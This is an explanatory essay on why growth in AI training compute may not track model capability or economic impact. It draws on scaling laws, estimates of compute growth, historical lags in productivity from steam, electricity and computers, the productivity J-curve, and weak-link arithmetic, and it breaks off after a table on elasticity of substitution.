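# Why growth in compute may not track growth in AI capability and real-world impact

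## What are compute, capability and impact, and why link them?

Compute is the computation used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Forecasters use its growth to estimate how good AI systems will become and how soon. Lawmakers in several jurisdictions have written rules that apply to a model once its training exceeds a set amount of compute. Both groups use compute as a proxy for what AI can do or how much it will change the world.

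Several steps separate compute from impact. A developer uses compute to build a model with some capability, meaning what the model can do under test conditions. People and firms then may or may not use the model. The model's impact is whatever changes in the world, good or bad, because they use it, and official statistics capture only some of that.

Suppose a model can find unusual clauses in contracts as reliably as a junior lawyer. A test can establish that capability in an afternoon. A law firm still has to buy access, check that its confidentiality rules allow it, and decide who is responsible for a missed clause. If the firm then reviews the same contracts in half the hours, the gain may appear in economic data. If its lawyers instead spend the saved hours reviewing contracts more carefully, clients benefit but measured output barely changes.

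Economists usually look for such effects in productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1%, and the stock of machines, buildings and software by 4%. If a third of national income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers, capital accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining percentage point is growth in total factor productivity, while labour productivity rises by 2%. A country can raise labour productivity just by buying more machines, so economists tend to watch total factor productivity for signs of a new technology, although it also includes any errors in measuring output, labour and capital.

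A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and all of them were slow to raise productivity. Many economists expect AI to be another general-purpose technology.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts the next token. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens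 behaviour that scores well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task.

A rule of thumb gives the cost of pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP needed per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI hardware, as 1,979 trillion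 8-bit operations per second. A single H100 running at that speed would need about 96 years to perform that many operations.

Inference involves only the prediction step, so it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The model in the example would have to process about 30 trillion tokens for inference to use as much compute as pretraining did.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out the extra compute that very long inputs require. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model may generate many attempts at each task, and which has to be added to get the full training compute.

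### Why compute became the favoured measure

Much of the appeal of compute as a measure is practical. Developers choose the number of parameters and training tokens, so they can calculate the total FLOP before training starts, whereas they can test a model's capability only once it exists. Compute also costs money, and large training budgets are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year.

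The chips are also traceable, because only a handful of companies design them in quantity and the buildings that house them have conspicuous power supplies. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total capacity in Epoch AI's sales data. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s.

These conveniences would matter little if compute had no regular connection to what models can do. Scaling laws appeared to provide one. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates the resources put into a model to its pretraining loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's uncertainty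 equals that of a choice among six equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, points out that a good predictor of text is equivalent to a good compressor of it, and argues that progress in training better compressors is the key to understanding advances in AI.

In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, reported that language models' loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. When neither model size nor data was the bottleneck, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%.

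Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The fit implied that developers should increase N and D in equal proportion, whereas the 2020 paper had favoured putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on a wide range of tests. The rule of thumb gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla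 and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, so the budgets were close and the better split won.

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, the 2022 equation gives a predicted loss of about 1.86 for the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model above. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. A developer could calculate both numbers before spending anything. Policymakers followed the same logic. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), governments preparing or revising laws on advanced AI in 2025 largely assumed that larger-scale pretraining was the path to more capable models.

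### What a scaling law leaves open

A scaling law predicts a model's loss for a given training recipe and kind of text, but not how useful the model will be. If a larger model lowers the loss from 1.86 to 1.81, we can't tell from that whether it can prove a theorem or run a payroll.

Predicting particular skills from loss has proved hard. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. Loss depends on the probability the model gives to the right continuation. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probability it gives to the few wrong answers listed, which fluctuates with scale in ways the loss does not reveal. Other researchers have since extrapolated better by fitting curves directly from compute to benchmark accuracy, though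 on fairly small models. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, still counts loss among the flawed signals for this purpose, despite its smoothness.

The gap is visible in the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them to what happened after pretraining. The comparison is slightly unreliable because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between the two models. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

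The condition that the recipe is held fixed also matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found, on the same OpenAI data, that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Because developers change compute and methods at the same time, a plot of loss against date cannot by itself separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

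Loss is still useful. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining.

### How fast compute is growing

Writers on AI often quote a single growth rate for "compute". There are several, and they describe different things.

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5× a year | since 2020 |
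| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5× a year | since 2024 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6× | one year, to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's whole stock of compute | about 4× a year | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |

All four are Epoch AI's estimates. The first is for individual training runs at the frontier and has a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which started from 2018, found growth of about 4.2 times a year. This growth came about because each year developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, ran them for about 1.5 times as long, and got about 1.4 times the speed from each.

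Total capacity, which includes every AI chip in the world whether it trains a frontier model, answers chatbot queries or ranks advertisements, roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. The five best-resourced AI developers probably had access to less than half. Growth in new capacity has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. It may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find that change statistically significant and suggests it may reflect a lull between chip generations.

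The two quantities differ enormously in size. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen million H100s at full rated speed would do that much computation in under five hours. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, but no plausible correction for this closes the gap. Even one company's stock of chips is far larger than any one run requires. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. A boom in chip sales may therefore mean bigger models, more experiments, or more customers for existing models.

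The capacity figures rest largely on sales records. The figure for training runs is less certain, because developers mostly keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. On 4 December 2026 McCandlish, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders generally overestimate the number. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the FLOP count includes reinforcement learning. Fivefold annual growth is the best public estimate of the trend, but it may be too high for some leading developers in 2026.

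### Two claims that are easy to confuse

One reason compute can be misleading is that capability may grow faster or slower than compute does. Better methods can produce more capability from the same number of FLOP, or each further multiplication of compute may add less capability than the one before. Researchers could investigate both possibilities by testing models in the laboratory.

Capability has no natural unit, so "tracking" cannot mean that capability grows in proportion to compute. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. We cannot say whether 14 points is large or small relative to a fivefold increase in compute, because the size of a point depends on the modelling choices behind the index. A forecaster can instead test whether a given amount of compute predicts a given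 score, and whether the same prediction still works a year later.

The other claim is that impact may lag capability. This depends on whether firms adopt a model that has passed its tests, what they have to change first, and how long the results take to show up in the statistics. The evidence comes mostly from economics and history.

Neither claim implies the other. Someone can believe that capability is growing much faster than compute and also that the economy will need decades to absorb it. Productivity figures can stay flat even when models are very strong, if few firms have learned to use them, and a cheaper training run does not speed up a hospital's procurement. A forecast based on compute can underestimate how much capability will grow and overestimate how much that capability will affect the economy, yet look accurate for a while because the two errors cancel.

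## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

Economists who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually cite the steam engine, electric power and the computer as precedents. By the usual estimates, steam took about 80 years to clearly raise national productivity in Britain, and electricity took about 40 years in the United States. Computers had their clearest effect in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor went on sale.

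Steam horsepower, the capacity of electric motors in factories, and the number of calculations a dollar could buy all grew quickly while productivity lagged behind. Compute is also growing quickly now, and it may likewise be a poor proxy for impact.

### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. It needed about 12.5 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, whereas the older Newcomen engines needed about 30. British industry nevertheless adopted it slowly. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts Britain's total steam power at 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, when steam had only just matched water power.

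The cost of steam power explains much of the delay. Early engines worked at low pressure, and a horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines used far less coal but needed better boilers, so they became worth buying for textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. By 1870 a horsepower cost £8 a year, and Britain had about two million steam horsepower, almost half of it in mining and cotton.

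Crafts estimated steam's effect on the economy with growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam could contribute in two ways. Workers could have more steam power to use, which Crafts valued by multiplying the growth in horsepower per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned. Steam power could also become cheaper, freeing resources for other uses. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the real annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Across 9.7 million horsepower, this saved about £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP, which is roughly 0.05% a year over the forty years.

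The result depends heavily on the income share. From 1760 to 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but income from engines was about 0.1% of national income, so the extra power added 0.004 percentage points a year to growth. From 1850 to 1870, horsepower per worker grew only a little faster, at 5.2% a year, but the income share had risen to 1.2%, and the contribution was about fifteen times as large.

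Steam contributed very little to Britain's measured growth in the classic decades of the industrial revolution. Including the effects of cheaper power and railways, it added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.02 points in 1800–30. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50 and peaked at only 0.38 points in 1850–70, before falling to 0.21 points in 1870–1910.

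The method misses indirect benefits, such as new ways of organising production that steam made possible. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors first developed the main advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. They may have been larger afterwards, when better engines helped manufacturers concentrate in cities, so counting them would probably shift the estimated gains even later.

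Railways raised productivity much sooner after their introduction than factory engines did. The first major line, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and railways were already adding 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1830–50. When steam's contribution peaked at 0.38 points, railways supplied 0.26 of them. Britain had built railways very quickly, and by 1855 the railway capital stock equalled 30% of GDP.

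### Electricity

Thomas Edison's first commercial power stations were selling electricity by 1882, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, and electric motors were driving factory machines a year later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that motors accounted for less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Electricity therefore overtook steam only around 1920.

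A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter countershafts and then to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop an entire floor. By estimates from the time, turning the shafting took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

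At first, factory owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement helped factories some distance from cheap water power, but a factory that needed a lot of power could often still get it more cheaply from steam.

In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, spread over perhaps 40 shops. A manager could shut down one department while the others kept running, and could place a new wing at right angles to the main building. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the switch saved less than 1% of total costs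 even at best.

The large gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load. A motor shared by a group could be sized for the average load, since the machines rarely all ran at full load together. But with unit drive, machines no longer had to line up with a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and materials travelled less. With the belts gone, owners could install overhead cranes, better lighting and skylights, and workers could carry portable power tools to a large workpiece. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

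Unit drive also meant that roofs and walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building with materials moving through it in a line. Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" made this history famous among economists, and he and Gavin Wright discuss such layouts in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

This took until the 1920s partly because most owners already had a factory that worked. David and Wright argue that it did not pay to scrap serviceable buildings and equipment that suited the old system, so many firms just added motors to what they had. The machines also had to change. As late as 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines for unit drive. Cheap power from utilities arrived late too. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their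 motor capacity, and purchased power took over only during the following decade.

The table compares the timing of the productivity gain with the growth in motors. It combines Devine's figures with motor capacities for 1899 and 1909 from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

| Decade | Electric motor capacity in US manufacturing | Output per hour in US manufacturing |
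|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | grew almost tenfold | rose 14% |
| 1909–1919 | grew about 3.4-fold | rose 12% |
| 1919–1929 | grew about 2.2-fold | rose 72% |

Motor capacity grew fastest while productivity was growing slowly, and productivity surged after the growth in motors had slowed. Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64% while hours worked fell by 5% and capital rose by only 8%. David and Wright put total factor productivity growth in manufacturing at 0.2% a year in 1909–19 and 5.3% in 1919–29. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

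Electrification was only part of the reason productivity surged in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Expensive labour gave employers a strong reason to reorganise, and high investment gave them new plants in which to do it. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes and electrification. They also suggest that the war delayed investment in unit drive, which would have pushed some of the gains from the 1910s into the 1920s.

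Other countries got different returns from the same technology. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6% before the First World War but far below the American rate. In Japan the rate roughly doubled to 4.3% in the 1920s, as small motors let workshops mechanise without installing steam engines.

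### Computers

Computers are the closest parallel to AI, because computing power grew exponentially and economists measured it. William Nordhaus, in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) reports that, in Nordhaus's later series, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 10,000 between 1990 and 2010. That means a dollar bought about 58% more computation each year.

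Growth in American output per hour slowed from about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972 to 1.3% a year between 1972 and 1988, according to official data reported in David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. The economist Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists soon named this puzzle the Solow paradox. David's 1990 article tried to explain it by comparison with electrification, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* in the newsletter Faster, Please.

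A revival began around 1995 and ended around 2004. The next table sets the two kinds of growth side by side.

| Period | Growth in computation per dollar, a year | Growth in US output per hour, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | about 55% | 3.1% |
| 1974–90 | about 55% | 1.4% |
| 1991–95 | about 58% | 1.5% |
| 1996–2001 | about 58% | 2.4% |
| 2005–15 | about 23% | about 1.3% |

The 55% and 58% are Nordhaus's long-run averages, and the rates differed between decades. The 23% is Coyle and Hampton's estimate for ordinary processors. The productivity figures for 1974 to 2001 come from Crafts, and the last productivity figure is based on data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Estimates for the early 1990s vary, and David, using data published in 1998, gives only 0.8% a year for 1988–96.

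The numbers in the table are rough, but they are enough to rule out a simple link between growth in computing and growth in productivity. Productivity growth fell by more than half after the early 1970s and rose by more than half in the late 1990s, but the growth rate of computing did not change that much at either point.

As with steam, computers added little to growth partly because they were still a small part of the economy's capital, even though they were common in offices. David cites estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel that the stock of computer hardware, adjusted for quality, grew by about 17% a year from 1987 to 1993. Because hardware accounted for only about 0.9% of national income, it added roughly 0.15 percentage points to annual economic growth. Including software raised the total to about 0.26 points.

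Crafts goes further and doubts that there was much of a paradox. On a broader definition that includes telecommunications, information technology contributed 0.68 points a year to productivity growth in 1974–90, which was half the total and more than steam contributed in its best decades. The contribution rose to 0.87 points in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) had already concluded that the contribution was fairly large before 1995. On this view, computers raised productivity quickly by historical standards, and people had expected too much.

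These numbers are a limited measure of impact for two reasons. Of the 1.79 points, 0.77 came from rising efficiency in the industries that make computers and related equipment. When a chip factory produces faster chips for the same money, productivity rises even if no bank or shop works any better. We also cannot work out from this accounting how fast productivity would have grown without computers, because firms might have invested in something else. Solow's observation and Crafts's figures are compatible if computers were helping while growth elsewhere in the economy was weak.

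The productivity slowdown after 2004 is harder to interpret. Coyle and Hampton asked whether slower progress in computing had caused it. They found that the cost of computation on ordinary processors fell by about 36% a year in 2000–05, 19% in 2005–15 and 3% in 2015–22. On graphics chips, which later became the standard hardware for AI, it fell by about 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% afterwards. They conclude that the overall decline slowed only from the mid-2010s and that the real obstacle to productivity was skills and organisation. However, their own estimates show the decline slowing sharply after 2005, with or without graphics chips, which is about when productivity growth slowed. A shortage of computing power probably didn't cause the slowdown, since a dollar still bought about a quarter more computation every year, but the break in the early 1970s is much clearer evidence that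 computing and productivity can diverge.

### Was the computer a slow revolution or a small one?

David set out three explanations for the Solow paradox. Official statistics might be missing the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the economy might be partway through a long and expensive transition. He favoured the third explanation and thought a strong resurgence in productivity was quite possible. Productivity growth had already picked up by the time the paper appeared in January 2000.

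The revival lasted less than ten years, though. David and Wright describe the surge of the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. No comparable era followed the late 1990s, and this is the strongest argument for the economist Robert Gordon's rival account.

Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that computers were a less important invention than electricity or the internal combustion engine. Computers changed how people handle information, communicate and entertain themselves, but did much less for food, housing, transport and health. In his account, businesses became more productive by replacing typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers, but this change was largely complete by the mid-2000s and no greater wave of gains was still to come. Coyle and Hampton question this view by asking why so many firms keep adopting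 digital tools if the tools do so little for productivity. One possible answer is that a tool can help a firm win customers from its rivals without raising the industry's total output.

Both accounts fit the flat productivity figures of the 1980s, so an observer in 1987 could not have used those figures to tell whether computers would raise productivity later, as the dynamo did, or were only a modest improvement to office work. Economists still disagree nearly forty years later. The growth of computing power can't settle the question, because it was very rapid on both accounts.

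### How far the pattern carries over

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and economists chose them because they turned out to matter. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of sixteen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and all of them succeeded. Such lists leave out inventions that disappointed, which would also have shown flat productivity in their early years. Proponents of nuclear power once promised electricity too cheap to meter, but no productivity surge followed. A slow start is therefore weak evidence that a boom is coming.

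Successful inventions can affect growth in quite different ways. Baily and colleagues compare the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. Electric light made work safer and easier, and productivity grew faster while it spread. Once every workplace had it, productivity stayed higher, but electric light no longer added to growth. An invention that raises output per hour by 3% and takes thirty years to spread adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth during that time and nothing afterwards. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept improving and prompted further inventions, such as the redesigned factory, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research itself more productive, which can raise growth for as long as the research continues. The computer, as Gordon describes it, looks rather like the light bulb. Baily and colleagues think generative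 AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but they expect it to take a long time to integrate into the economy.

The length of each delay also depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. Crafts's 2003 paper counts about 80 years from Watt's engine to steam's main effect, while *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's engine. Starting instead with Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 adds more than half a century. The 40 years for electricity are counted from the first power stations, but Michael Faraday had demonstrated the principle of the generator in 1831. Computers took about 25 years if the count begins with the microprocessor and about 50 if it begins with the electronic machines of the 1940s. Depending on the dates chosen, the delay either shrinks steadily from steam to computers or is longer for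 computers than for electricity.

A larger sample provides better evidence that adoption has sped up. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. This is a good reason not to apply steam's 80 years to anything invented today. But a technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it, let alone use it well. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that electric lighting and the personal computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Arrival times can shrink much more than the time it takes to reorganise a factory or an office.

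The causes of delay also differed. Much of the delay with steam came from waiting for better engines, since low-pressure engines were too expensive for most uses. Steam's capability was still developing, so its history is poor evidence that impact lags behind capability. Electricity is better evidence of such a lag. Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive by about 1900, and manufacturers had reported large gains from it, but most factories needed another twenty years to change their buildings, machines and power supply. Railways show that a technology can have a large effect within a couple of decades if a country invests heavily and can build the new system from scratch.

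Given these objections, the history does not support a fixed delay or guarantee that a boom will follow one. It does still show that growth in an input is a poor guide to growth in productivity. Steam horsepower per worker grew at a similar rate in the 1780s and the 1850s, with very different results. American factories multiplied their motor capacity almost tenfold between 1899 and 1909, but their output per hour rose little. They made large gains in the 1920s, when capacity only doubled, so even someone who knew the exact growth rate of motors would not have predicted that boom.

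## Why do gains wait for complementary investments?

By 1909 American factories had plenty of electric motors but few buildings or machines that suited them, and output per hour surged only after owners had rebuilt. Economists call such rebuilding a complementary investment, which is spending on the skills, reorganisation, data, equipment or rules that a technology needs before it produces gains. Two investments are complements if each makes the other more valuable, as single-storey factories and a motor on every machine did.

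In Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 theory of general-purpose technologies, one industry improves the technology while many others invent uses for it. For example, better chips make it more profitable to invent devices that contain them, and new devices enlarge the market for chips, which makes it more profitable to improve them. But neither side collects the full value of its own work. A chip maker can't charge for everything its customers gain from a faster chip, and a device's inventor doesn't profit when its sales help fund better chips for other firms' products. Both sides therefore invest less than would be best for the economy, and each has a reason to wait for the other.

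Compute mostly measures the effort that goes into supplying AI, and is a poor guide to what hospitals, banks and factories spend to use it. That spending can keep a technology's gains from showing up in the statistics for a while. Where firms do not spend the money, the gains may stay small however good the technology becomes.

### How uncounted investment distorts productivity

Written as an equation, growth in total factor productivity (g_A) is

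g_A = g_Y − a·g_K − (1 − a)·g_L

where g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and a is capital's share of income.

The equation gives the right answer only if statisticians can count all the output and all the capital. They record an investment when a firm buys a server. But if the firm's staff spend six months working out how to take orders online, statisticians record the hours as labour and usually record no new asset, even though the resulting process is intangible capital that will earn the firm money for years.

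Suppose a firm's staff and equipment never change, and it sells output worth 100 a year. It then moves labour worth 3 a year from production to redesigning its work processes, so its sales fall to 97. Later the redesign adds 5 a year, and the firm keeps labour worth 1 a year on further improvements, so its sales rise to 104.

| Stage | Output sold | Uncounted redesign work | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
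| Before the redesign | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| During the redesign | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| After the redesign | 104 | 1 | 105 |

Because capital and labour are constant, measured productivity moves exactly as sales do. It falls by 3% and then rises by 7.2%, since 104 is 7.2% more than 97. Total output stays level and then rises by 5%. The statistics first show a loss that did not happen, then a boom bigger than the real gain. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, a bit like the letter J. (A strict accountant would also count the finished redesign as capital, and would credit some of the 5% to that capital instead of to total factor productivity.)

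Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out the size of this error for a whole economy. For one type of asset, such as software, it is

true g_A − measured g_A = (m − 1) × i × (g_I − g_K)

where i is measured investment in the asset as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. The multiplier m is the total value that a firm creates for each dollar of measured investment. If a firm spends $1 on software and another $9 of effort on training and reorganisation, m is 10.

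If an economy invests 2% of its output in software, m is 10, and software investment grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the capital stock, official figures understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 5, or 0.9 points a year. If software investment slows to the same growth rate as the capital stock, the error disappears, even if firms are still building a lot of intangible capital. The output that statisticians miss this year then offsets the services of the intangible capital they missed in earlier years. If software investment slows further, official figures overstate productivity growth.

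The hardest quantity to estimate is m, because nobody records the intangible part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices, because investors pay for a company's trained staff and well-designed processes as well as its computers, while its accounts list only the computers. Comparing the market value of American listed companies with their recorded assets, they found that each dollar of research and development (R&D) capital went with about two to three dollars of market value. They had no similar company data for software and hardware, so they assumed a multiplier of 10, guided by an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang that found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a margin of error spanning roughly $4 to $20.

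The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) concludes that counting the intangibles tied to computer hardware and software raises US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official measure. Software accounts for most of this. In the 2018 version, software added 18.2% by the start of 2017 and hardware 4.4% by the end of 2016. Syverson (2022) put the hardware figure at 3.7% in slides on the paper. The revisions suggest how much these estimates depend on method. The estimates also depend on investors being right, since a high share price can reflect monopoly profits or excessive optimism as well as good processes.

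Software and hardware were at different points on the curve. According to the 2018 estimates, software investment was growing so fast that official figures understated productivity growth by 0.86 points a year at the end of 2016. Hardware investment had slowed, which led official figures to overstate growth by about 0.2 points. Computers had been in offices for decades by then, but firms were still building the intangible capital to go with their software.

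### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

The J-curve describes gains that exist but are not measured properly. Sometimes, though, the gains really are small because one part of the work has not improved. Economists call that part a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other component had been perfect.

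Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on how this applies to computers. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is clearly not 100 million times more productive.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a law firm spends half its hours drafting documents and half negotiating, and every case needs both in fixed proportions. Let s be the share of hours spent on drafting and x the number of times faster that drafting becomes. Work that used to take one hour now takes s/x hours of drafting and 1 − s hours of negotiating, so output per hour rises by a factor of

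1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

When s is 0.5, making drafting 10 times faster multiplies output per hour by 1.82, and making it 100 times faster multiplies output by 1.98. No speed-up can more than double output, because the negotiating still takes half an hour. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

The second tenfold improvement in drafting speed raises output by only 9%. If software could also take over most of the negotiating, so that s rose to 0.9, even a tenfold speedup would raise the firm's output per hour to 5.3 times its original level. A forecaster estimating what better AI will do for the firm should therefore focus less on how fast it drafts and more on how many of the firm's tasks it can do.

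Even the 1.82 figure holds only if the firm moves its freed-up drafters into negotiating. If they lack the skills, or if the firm keeps its old job descriptions, it will have idle drafters and finish no more cases than before. Retraining them is a complementary investment, and the firm may look less productive during the retraining.

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. Often people can do without some of a slow task if a fast one becomes cheap enough. A firm might draft three versions of a contract in advance and so shorten the negotiation. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two tasks changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. If workers can move freely between tasks, output per hour rises by a factor of

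(s·x^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

which becomes x^s when σ is exactly 1. For s = 0.5 the results are:

| Elasticity σ | Half the work 10 times faster | Half the work 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
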